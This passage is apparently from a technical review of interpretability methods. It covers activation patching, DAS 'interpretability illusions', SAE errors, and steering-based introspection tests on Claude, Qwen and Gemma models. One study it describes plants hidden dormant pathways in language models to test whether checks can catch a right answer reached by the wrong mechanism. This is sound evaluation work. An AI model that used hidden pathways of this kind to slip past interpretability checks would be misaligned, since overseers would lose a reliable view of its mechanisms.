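A change can also be harmless because a later layer uses only rough information. Suppose a and b are both 1 on some inputs and both 3 on others, and the next layer uses only the sign of b. Copying b = 1 into a state where a = 3 creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but b is still positive, so the output is the same. Grant and colleagues argue that this kind of divergence does not cross the boundaries that matter to the computation.

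Even a change in the null space can undermine some claims. Adding 1 to both x and y leaves x − y the same because the two changes cancel. That is harmless if the claim concerns the layer's output, but not if it concerns what each weight contributes. In slides about the work, Grant and colleagues distinguish the claim to have found "a computational pathway" for a behaviour from the claim to have found "the computational pathway". B1 + m supports the first claim about u₃ but not the second.

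A definition tied to the claim arguably gives researchers little help with a real model, where they can't list every natural state or work out each unit's role by hand. Grant and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to identify harmful divergence for every claim, and that reducing divergence isn't guaranteed to remove dormant pathways.

### Distance is a poor warning sign

A patched state's distance from natural ones may be a poor guide to how far the patch can be trusted. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced a model's internal states with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then with random points at the same distance from the original states. At every layer, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites this result as evidence that the reconstruction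 errors are "pathological".

Gurnee ruled out one suspected cause, the tendency of SAEs to make features too weak, but didn't find the real one. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* later showed that the errors are far from random. A linear formula applied to the original state can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length, and larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones. An SAE therefore repeatedly leaves out or distorts some of the same information, which makes it less surprising that its errors do more damage than random ones of equal size. A researcher who edits one SAE feature and inserts the reconstruction may be measuring the effect of this error as well as the edit.

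Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested distance directly by planting dormant pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The models' tasks were to make a verb agree with its subject and to choose "he" or "she" for a noun such as "king". Like u₃, a planted unit switches on only when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. They set each threshold above the highest value the sum reached on any of their prompts, so the planted units stayed off for all of them.

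They then patched the models and looked for cases where the patch produced the intended answer. If switching off the planted pathways flipped that answer, they counted the case as a success by the wrong mechanism.

For each measure of distance, Liu and Chen calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success would score higher than a genuine one; guessing would give 0.5. On the pronoun task, two measures of distance from natural states, including one that Grant and colleagues had used, scored 0.21 to 0.46 across the models, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine ones did. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on either task. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger change.

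Their alternative is to rerun the patched network while holding each later neuron within the range it shows on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. In Grant and colleagues' small network, this would hold u₃ at zero and cancel the change in B1 + m. It would not alter B2 + m, because u₁ = 0.25 also occurs in A1.

In the language models, this method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal ranges. When Liu and Chen kept every neuron within its range, so that only the combination of their values was unnatural, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

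They also ran the method on models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful whole-state, mean-difference and DAS patches depended heavily on out-of-range activity. This is good evidence that silent units like u₃ rarely explain why common interventions succeed on these tasks. It is weak evidence about unnatural combinations, though, because the same test detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range.

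Liu and Chen found suspicious cases in Qwen2.5-7B when they barred DAS from using the one or four directions that best explained the variation in natural states. About 30% of the remaining successes on verb agreement depended heavily on out-of-range activity. They call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

The results also affect how far researchers can rely on simple distance checks. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how models arrive at the confidence they state, compared its interventions in Gemma 3 with natural variation over 3,000 trials. The altered states kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction, and their lengths changed by no more than 10%. The paper concludes that the altered states stayed well within the natural range. But natural states at the same position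 typically had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 to one another, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusual. Interventions at different token positions shifted the state by similar amounts but affected confidence at only one, which is stronger evidence for the paper's case because a general disturbance of the model wouldn't easily explain it.

### Asking a model about an inserted concept

Researchers have also used divergent states to test whether a language model can report on its own internal state. They rely on activation steering, which adds a vector to that state to push the model towards a topic. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a "cat" vector that makes a model start talking about cats unprompted.

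*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that, under practical assumptions, steering almost surely puts the model in a state that no prompt can reproduce. This alone doesn't make a steering experiment's results misleading, because the steered state could be very close to a natural one or differ only in ways that don't affect later layers.

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025) presented experiments on the company's Claude models. In the main experiment, described in the full paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers told a model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. To make a vector for a concept such as text in capital letters, they recorded the model's activations on a prompt written in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. They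 then added this vector to the model's activations from just before the first trial until the end of its reply. The injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

When a concept was injected at a suitable layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and identified the concept about 20% of the time. Without an injection, the production models made no false reports in 100 trials. In the examples the paper highlights, the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

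Steering could also make a model name a concept without any self-knowledge. A model that starts a sentence with "I am thinking about" might finish it with "love" because the vector makes that word more likely. The researchers therefore asked whether the model noticed an unexpected thought, so that it had to answer yes or no before naming a concept. They acknowledge that they did not directly show an internal representation of the model's own state. They also warn that the model may have made up details in its replies, such as calling the thought "overly intense".

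The experiment is evidence that these models can sometimes report a change someone has made inside them. It isn't enough to show that they accurately report their ordinary internal states, because the injected states don't arise in ordinary operation.

Jack Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's work on what it calls model psychiatry, finds noticing the injection more interesting than naming the concept, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*. But a model could notice an injection by detecting that something was wrong, without any access to the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore measures detection and identification separately. In one test, the researchers begin the model's reply with a statement that it has detected an injected thought, then check whether it goes on to name the right concept. This shows whether a model can identify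 a concept even when it wouldn't have reported an injection.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models detect an injection without access to its content. In more than 87,000 injection trials on a Qwen and a Llama model, the researchers recorded whether each positive report named the right concept, named a wrong one or stayed vague. Strong injections and injections in late layers often produced garbled or irrelevant replies, which they excluded when calculating detection rates. The garbled replies show that some injections disrupt the model badly, and a weaker injection might cause a milder disruption that the model can still report coherently.

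The best support for the opposite reading comes from *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026). When asked about injected thoughts, Gemma-3-27B named the exact concept in 31.3% of trials. With the same injection but a prompt that didn't ask about thoughts, it named the concept in only 3.3%, so ordinary steering can't account for most of the correct answers. Random vectors of the same relative strength produced no correct identifications, and the model reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. This model's reports seem to depend on which concept the researchers injected.

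Qwen3-VL-8B behaved differently in the same study. It reported 61% of concept injections but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials, below its 8.7% rate under steering alone. Its reports therefore fit the disturbance reading much better, and the two readings may each be right about different models.

*Latent Introspection* tests for another possible source of error by injecting a concept earlier in the conversation and switching the vector off before the model replies. It reports that models can still detect the injection, so the vector doesn't have to be active during the reply. But the injection could leave traces in the stored states that the model reads when it answers, so this result doesn't settle whether the model detects the concept or the disturbance.

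Qwen3-VL-8B reported only 9% of random injections. This may be because it responds to the concept, or because random vectors disturbed it less than concept vectors did. In Gurnee's experiment, random changes disturbed a model's predictions much less than SAE errors of the same size. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need random vectors that disturb later layers as much as the concept vectors do, even if that means making them longer.

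## Patching one direction can activate an unused pathway

In Grant and colleagues' small network, the patch activated a dormant pathway by pushing a sum past a threshold. Patching a single direction can activate such a pathway even in a network without thresholds, where the output is a weighted sum. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion, because the output changes as if the patch had replaced a feature that the network uses.

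The direction that causes this is the sum of a disconnected part and a dormant part. The disconnected part differs between the base and source runs but doesn't affect later computation. The dormant part can affect later computation, but its value is nearly the same on all ordinary inputs. Patching either part alone therefore does almost nothing. When a researcher patches along the full direction, the difference in the disconnected part determines how far the state moves, and this movement also changes the dormant part.

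### Three neurons

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that turns a number x into the hidden state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = x(1, 0, 1) and then outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x. The signal travels through h₃, while h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant.

Suppose x is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, and we patch along d = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source state minus the base state is (4, 0, 4), which has a component of 4/√2 along d. The patch therefore adds (4/√2)d = (2, 2, 0) to the base state, which becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source output, although h₃ still has its base value. For any base input x and source input x′, the patched state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is x′.

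| Copied from the source run (x = 5) into the base run (x = 1) | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂, each separately | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

A researcher who looks only at the output can't distinguish the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the patch of h₃. Distance from the natural states, which are all multiples of (1, 0, 1), doesn't help either. The first patch produces (3, 2, 1), which is about 2.4 from the nearest natural state, and patching h₃ produces a state about 2.8 away.

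Makelov and colleagues also prove that an equal mix of the two parts has the strongest effect if the dormant part is constant. If the direction makes an angle α with the disconnected part, the patch moves the dormant part by sin α cos α times the difference in the disconnected part. This shift is largest at 45 degrees, where it is half the difference. In the example, the difference is 4, so the patch moves h₂ by 2, and h₂'s weight of 2 doubles the effect to 4.

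### A name's position in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model using the IOI task. In Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads (layers 7 and 8) send the name mover heads (layers 9 to 11) a signal that mainly indicates whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. The layer 8 MLP sits between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

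This MLP expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 hidden activations, and a weight matrix projects them back to 768. The matrix's null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the activations within it has no effect on the matrix's output. The directions orthogonal to the null space form the row space, and only the component of the activations in the row space affects the output.

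Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch would make the model give the wrong name. They measured the percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names that the patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average. They tested the directions on names and sentence templates not used in training.

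| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

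Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half the logit difference. Dropping the null-space part of the direction eliminated most of that effect, even though the layer's output can't depend on that part. The two parts of the direction had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix that the theory predicts. The null-space part also separated the two name orders much more clearly than the row-space part did.

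They then measured the MLP's output to the residual stream along the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. Ordinarily, this output barely depended on the order of the names. After the patch, it depended strongly on the order, with the opposite sign. This is good evidence that the patch made the MLP send a signal it doesn't normally send.

A single direction might be too narrow to capture how the MLP represents position, so Makelov and colleagues also trained a 100-dimensional subspace. Patching it removed 62% of the logit difference. They then split each of the 100 directions into null-space and row-space parts and patched all 200 parts independently, so that differences in the null space could no longer change the row-space parts. The effect fell to 17%. Patching the parts independently is the large-scale equivalent of copying h₁ and h₂ separately in the toy network.

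The residual-stream direction behaved differently. Every part of the stream can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues defined its row space as the part that three name mover heads use to compute their attention. Removing the rest of the direction reduced the patch's effect from 140.7% to 127.5%. The trained direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name movers are most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts along the trained direction for the two name orders.

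These results support Makelov and colleagues' recommendation to run DAS at bottlenecks such as the residual stream. Every component that writes to a token position adds to the same stream, so an earlier component's signal can't bypass a patch made there. Makelov and colleagues also recommend checking which components write to a trained direction and which read from it, instead of relying on the final output alone.

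### Changing facts by patching or editing

The second experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) used 40 pairs of facts that the model recalled correctly. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP to change one answer into the other, for example "Paris" into "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". The patches succeeded, but the effect disappeared when they kept only the row-space part of the direction. Patching the whole MLP also barely changed the logits. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part and about 0.4 with the row-space part.

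These patches are closely related to ROME, a method for editing facts developed by Meng and colleagues, who also introduced the noise method for locating facts. ROME changes a fact by adding a small correction abᵀ, where a and b are vectors, to an MLP's down-projection matrix W. The correction has rank one, so it can only add multiples of a to the layer's output.

Write u_b and u_s for the MLP's hidden activations in the base and source runs, and v for the patched direction. The patch changes the MLP's output by

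(v · (u_s − u_b)) Wv,

while the edit changes it by

(b · u_b) a.

The two changes are equal if a = (v · (u_s − u_b)) Wv and b · u_b = 1, so every patch along one direction of the MLP's activations has a matching rank-one edit. The patch acts at only one token while the edit acts at every token, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the model's answers.

They also did the reverse, starting from ROME edits and looking for interventions along a single direction that would imitate them. To get a close match, they had to allow direction vectors with length greater than one and set the activation along the direction to zero instead of copying it from a source run. In layers 20 to 35, these interventions closely resembled the edits. When they removed the null-space part of the directions, the interventions produced less than a thousandth of the possible increase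 in the new answer's probability.

Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it. The edit may work by activating a dormant pathway. It still serves its purpose, which is to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues judged their imitations by the new answer's probability and the overall disturbance to the model, so they don't know whether the imitations would also change related facts correctly.

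### Why the effect should be common

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions whenever one component sends a feature to another through the residual stream and an MLP between them plays no part in the task. The dormant part should exist because the MLP's down-projection can write any direction in the residual stream, including the one that carries the feature. The disconnected part should exist because the MLP receives the feature in its input. If the feature survives the nonlinearity, the hidden activations will vary with it, and most of their dimensions lie in the down-projection's null space.

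The uncertain part of the argument is whether the feature survives the nonlinear step. Using ordinary web text, Makelov and colleagues compared the geometry of GPT-2 small's activations before that step with their geometry afterwards in the null space. In every layer except the first, a linear fit explained about 80% or more of the variation in the later measurements, so the nonlinear step preserved most of the geometry.

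They also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights, whose outputs were scaled to be as large as the layer 8 MLP's. They kept the real MLP in place and added to its output only the change that the patch caused in the random MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the real MLP had. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so finding an effective direction in an MLP is poor evidence that the MLP learned to carry the feature.

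The argument that this effect is common is still partly informal. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the effect on two tasks in GPT-2 models but did not measure how often it misleads researchers who use DAS elsewhere.

### The argument about null spaces

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that directions of this kind will be common but object to calling them illusions. They think networks often spread a variable over many neurons, and that a method that searches for such distributed representations should be able to find these directions too. They see the results as facts about how networks work.

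In their main technical argument, Wu and colleagues apply the test of removing the null-space part to h₃ in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine carrier of the signal. The output 2h₂ + h₃ doesn't change if h₂ falls by 1 while h₃ rises by 2, so the null space includes (0, −1, 2). The direction (0, 0, 1) therefore splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With base input 1 and source input 5, Wu and colleagues calculate that patching the row-space part raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. They conclude that the test would reject a genuine direction.

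But this calculation leaves the row-space part at a length of about 0.45, and the patching formula requires a direction of length one. Once rescaled, the row-space part is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives the full output of 5, so the apparent illusion disappears. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales the two parts, but they wrongly state that this would make the illusion larger.

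Even with the correction, the test still doesn't work in this network. The row-space part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 points in the same direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5, so patching it also gives the full output. Because the output is a single number, the row space has only one dimension, and any direction that affects the output passes the test. In GPT-2 small's MLP, the row space has 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions.

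Wu and colleagues' more general point doesn't depend on the faulty example. Ordinary inputs make a network's states vary along certain directions, which need not be at right angles to the null space of later weights. A direction that the network uses will usually have some null-space part, so the presence of one doesn't show that the network ignores the direction. The relevant measure is how much of the direction's effect depends on that part. In GPT-2 small, the MLP direction kept 29% of its effect without its null-space part, while the residual-stream direction kept 91%.

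They also say that interchange interventions stay within the set of states that inputs produce. The toy network is a counterexample, since neither (3, 2, 1) nor the state produced by patching h₃ is a multiple of (1, 0, 1).

### Objections to the experiments

Wu and colleagues find the evidence from real models weak. On the IOI task, the MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of answers, although the model was right 91.6% of the time. They consider this a failure to find any relevant structure and compare it with accuracies of about 85% in their own work on another model. They also criticise the logit-difference measure because it can show a large relative change when nothing important has happened. If a patch lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half the logit difference without changing the answer.

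That example starts from a model that is almost undecided. In the IOI experiment, the average logit difference was about 3.3, which makes the right name about 27 times as likely as the wrong one, so removing 46.7% of that difference is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads together send the position signal, so changing one component will rarely flip the answer.

Wu and colleagues' own results support this defence. When they trained a DAS direction on each attention head in layer 8 separately, every head had an interchange intervention accuracy of 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the position signal. Together, those two heads still scored below 20%. If the MLP's score of 4% meant that it contained no relevant structure, the same reasoning would wrongly rule out the individual heads that do carry the signal.

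The two groups nevertheless agree about where the model uses the position signal. Wu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Within that layer, accuracy rose from about 11% at the input to about 69% at the output, and the output of the attention heads alone reached about 48%. This confirms Makelov and colleagues' finding that DAS can find the signal in the residual stream.

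Wu and colleagues also warn that activations can correlate strongly with a concept and have little effect on the output, so comparing their distributions can't establish a causal claim. The warning is fair for the plots that show the null-space part separating the two name orders. But Makelov and colleagues use those plots to explain where the difference comes from, and they test the causal claim by patching the parts separately. They don't claim that the null-space part affects the output when patched alone.

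The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this aligns the network with the trivial hypothesis that the model returns the source input's answer, and that the direction would probably fail on other facts. The experiment shows that such patches and edits are possible in layers where the whole-MLP patch has little effect, but it gives little information about how often DAS would mislead a researcher who trained on many facts and tested on new ones. Makelov and colleagues partly concede this in the conference version, where they note that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

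### How much depends on the word "illusion"

Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the conference version and the reply. Makelov, Wu and their colleagues agree that the patches change the output, that the mechanism should be widespread and that the residual stream is a better place to look for the position signal. Wu and colleagues write that well-supported examples would be "interesting evidence of latent causal structure". The MLP experiment supports this claim about capacity, because the MLP can influence which name the model outputs. Makelov and colleagues use "illusion" for the further conclusion that the MLP carries the position signal in normal operation, so to that extent both descriptions can be right.

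But choosing a different word doesn't settle what counts as the network's real structure. The toy network can be rewritten in rotated coordinates so that one coordinate, along (1, 1, 0)/√2, carries the whole signal. The other two are then disconnected and dormant, and h₃ is a mixture of them. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. They argue that a network can have several correct high-level descriptions and that interventions may not single out one of them.

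Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. They reply that in a transformer, the corresponding rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream. They think this would give a worse explanation, because attention heads and MLPs seem to have different functions. Their argument therefore depends partly on treating these components as meaningful units.

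Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the position signal but push the output in opposite directions. Patching the whole MLP would then barely change the output, while patching one subspace would reveal that subspace's effect. The toy network does this with (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2, which change the output by +4 and −4. Researchers have found attention heads that partly cancel one another, which gives the idea some support. But Makelov and colleagues doubt that near-exact cancellation is common, and would be surprised if every MLP between two communicating components worked this way.

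Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, to a first approximation, part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the opposite way. An effect like the MLP direction's must therefore involve some cancellation, whether or not the network learned to use it. The random-weight experiment favours Makelov and colleagues' interpretation, because an MLP that had learned nothing also contained an effective direction, but it doesn't prove that the real MLP plays no part in the task.

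## Interventions trained to succeed can report effects larger than the network's

In Makelov and colleagues' IOI experiment, patching one trained direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while patching the whole stream removed 123.6%. This is odd because the whole stream contains everything along that direction.

Other published results show the same pattern. *CausalGym* (2024), by Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts, is a benchmark for methods that find which part of a language model's state controls a grammatical choice. On the median task, DAS scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. In a 2024 sentiment study by Tigges and colleagues, one DAS direction scored 109.8% on a scale where whole-state patching scores 100%.

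Researchers usually treat a larger effect as stronger evidence that the patched part carries the concept. In a preprint, Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that most of the extra effect comes from the training objective. The usual objective for distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps rewarding larger effects even after they exceed the effect of patching the whole state.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

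Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the source and base states, and let z be the log odds of the source answer over the base answer. A small change v in the state changes z by about w · v, where the gradient w lists how sensitive z is to each number in the state. This first-order approximation ignores any change in the gradient as the state changes.

Whole-state patching changes the state by Δ, so its effect is w · Δ. Patching along a direction d of length one changes the state by d(d · Δ), so its effect is

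e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ).

The changes along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to Δ, so their effects add up to w · Δ. If one direction has a larger effect than the whole state, the effects of the others must sum to a negative number. A direction can have this larger effect without isolating the concept any better.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two coordinates. The input changes only the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output depends on both, with w = (1, 1).

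| What is patched | Change in the state | Change in z |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction (0.924, 0.383), halfway between Δ and w | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction at right angles to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The halfway direction moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the input never changes that coordinate. The remaining direction moves it back by the same amount, which is why its effect is negative. Both shifts come from splitting Δ this way, and the network has no separate mechanism that opposes the answer.

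If w is (0, 1) instead, the whole-state effect is 0, but the direction halfway between Δ and w still has an effect of 0.5. This direction combines a disconnected part with a dormant part, which Makelov and colleagues call an illusion.

For many pairs of inputs, the average effect of a direction is dᵀMd, where

M = ½ · average of (wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ).

The trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the average whole-state effect. An eigenvector of M is a direction that M only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which M multiplies it. The largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is the largest average effect that any single direction can have. In the example, M has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), so its trace is 1 and its eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207. For a single pair,

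λ₁ = ½(w · Δ + |w| |Δ|),

which is larger than w · Δ unless w and Δ point the same way.

Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron network is linear, so these formulas are exact for it. Patching along their direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 raised the output from 1 to 5, the same as patching the whole state. Patching along the direction with the largest effect would raise it to about 9.3.

This comparison also shows that checking whether a direction's effect exceeds the whole state's is a poor test for a dormant pathway. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 uses a dormant pathway without exceeding the whole state's effect, and the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful does exceed it. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that they measure effect size, which can't establish whether a direction is the one that carries the variable.

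### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested the account at the readout, the state at the last position after the last layer. Everything that influences the answer passes through this state, so patching the whole state there gives exactly the total effect, T. They used fourteen models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-32B, and 90 tasks on grammar, sentiment, facts and IOI. In every task, a successful patch should produce the source input's own next token.

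For each model and task, they trained single DAS directions with several objectives from the same three random starting points. The usual objective, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the source answer. It keeps falling as that probability rises, so minimising it can push a patch's effect beyond T. They compared it with a squared error, which penalises a patch for moving the log odds by more or less than the total effect.

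In 1,124 of the 1,168 combinations of model and task, they found a direction whose effect was significantly above T. Cross-entropy DAS exceeded T in 1,096 of these. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model. The squared-error objective ended a median of 3.0% from T, and an objective that matches the source run's whole next-token distribution also ended near T in the median case. The models, data and starting directions were the same, so the objective must have caused the difference.

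When a task has only two possible answers, the gradients of all its pairs point along nearly the same line. If θ is the angle between that line and the average change in the state, the largest possible effect is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times T. The median angle was 79.7°, which gives about 3.3. In the thirteen models that don't cap their logits, angles measured before training predicted the largest effect on new pairs to within a median of 2.1–5.6% per model. The approximation was less accurate for Gemma-2-9B, which does cap its logits, and removing the cap closed most of the gap.

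Most of the failures also fit the explanation. Of the 28 combinations in which cross-entropy DAS did not exceed T, 27 used pairs whose base answer was "ever", which the models typically gave a probability of 0.003–0.006. Making such an unlikely word even less likely barely lowers the cross-entropy, so training stopped short of the largest effect.

One alternative explanation is that whole-state patching also copies a second feature, which counteracts the change in the answer. In the benchmark's number-agreement tasks, for instance, the base and source differ in the noun as well as its number ("senators" and "minister"). Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that differ only in number, and DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations.

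The excess also remained on new sentences that resembled the training sentences. On IOI templates that DAS hadn't seen, its effect was above T in all 13 models tested. When the test sentences differed more from the training sentences, its effect was usually below T. The median effect was 0.45 T on different grammatical constructions and 0.83 T when a sentiment direction trained on film reviews was tested on other templates.

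Testing a single direction can also miss an excess that a larger subspace would show. On IOI with twenty names, different pairs of names need different directions in the output, and no single direction exceeded T in any model. DAS exceeded T every time it used 16 or more directions.

### Effects away from the network's route

Inside the network, researchers usually patch one word at one layer and leave the rest of the layer as it was in the base run. The whole-state effect may then not equal T, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it at each place. They patched every second layer on 78 tasks in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters. Cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the change in the input could reach, by a median of 0.14 T.

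A word's state might matter only in combination with another word's, so they also measured how much each place added when copied together with one other part of the sentence. They used the larger of the two effects for each place, and DAS still exceeded whole-state patching at 15,998 places.

The table shows averages over 100 pairs of base and source reviews with opposite opinions, using one template in Qwen2.5-0.5B: "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Effects are in units of T. The last column gives the effect of DAS when every later attention weight stays at its value from the base run.

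| Patched place | Whole state | DAS | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I" before "cherished", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At "cherished", almost all of the excess depends on attention. An attention head scores each earlier word and converts the scores into weights that determine how much each word contributes to the head's output. If a is the gradient of the score for the patched word, whole-state patching changes that score by about a · Δ. Patching a single direction can raise it by as much as ½(a · Δ + |a| |Δ|), for the same geometric reason as before. It can therefore raise the attention to a word even when patching the word's whole state would leave that attention unchanged.

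The softmax that converts attention scores to weights can magnify this difference. If a word's weight starts at 0.01, it stays small until the word's score has risen by several points, and reaches about one half when the score has risen by 4.6. A trained direction may raise the score that far when whole-state patching doesn't, and the head then gives substantial weight to a word that would otherwise have had almost none.

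Over all 18,221 places, fixing attention removed 39% of the summed DAS effect, compared with 10% of the whole-state patching effect. It removed 58% of the DAS effect's excess over whole-state patching. Fixing attention typically removed 57–72% of the DAS effect on tasks about words such as "any" and about questions such as "what did she see", but only 16–26% on agreement. The formula for the attention score explains how the effect can arise, but it was no better than simple measures, such as the original attention weight, at predicting where attention would matter.

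At 4,300 places, DAS changed the answer although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when another part of the sentence was patched too. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these off-route effects, because the network doesn't measurably carry the difference between the two inputs to its answer through those places. Most are small, with a median of 0.04 T, and nine in ten are below 0.43 T. Holding attention fixed removed 75% of their sum.

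These effects appear to come from dormant pathways, and they occur in unmodified models on ordinary tasks. They don't require an unusually large change to the patched state, since patching along one direction never moves the state further than patching the whole state does.

### How much of the excess belongs to the method

Inside the network, directions trained with squared error toward T also had larger effects than whole-state patching, by a median of 0.09 T, compared with 0.11 T for cross-entropy. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used the whole-state effect at each place as the target, the trained directions had effects close to it. This is good evidence that the training target determines the size of the effect. It doesn't show that the new directions carry the concept, because a direction can produce the right effect through the wrong mechanism, as (1, 1, 0)/√2 does.

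An untrained direction can also produce an excess. Outside IOI, patching along the average difference between the states gave 0.88 times the summed whole-state effect, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times. So the network and the inputs determine which effects are possible, and the DAS training objective selects one of the largest. The excess is therefore evidence about the network's capacity rather than its normal operation.

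Whole-state patching is also the wrong standard for some hypotheses. RAVEL, another benchmark, includes tests in which a patch should change one attribute of an entity and leave its other attributes alone. Copying the whole state changes all of them, so it should fail these tests. A trained direction that beats whole-state patching on such a test may have isolated the attribute.

The preprint's results inside networks are also narrower than those at the readout. They cover single directions in small models and three grammar tasks in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the grammar tasks, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 1,322 of 1,352 places. None of the models had been trained to follow instructions.

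### The CausalGym ranking

*CausalGym* compares seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks, using Pythia models of nine sizes. In one task, the model should continue "No farmer … has caught" with "any" and "The farmer … has caught" with "some". A method's score is the average, over layers, of its largest effect at any part of the sentence. The paper's conclusion calls DAS's performance impressive.

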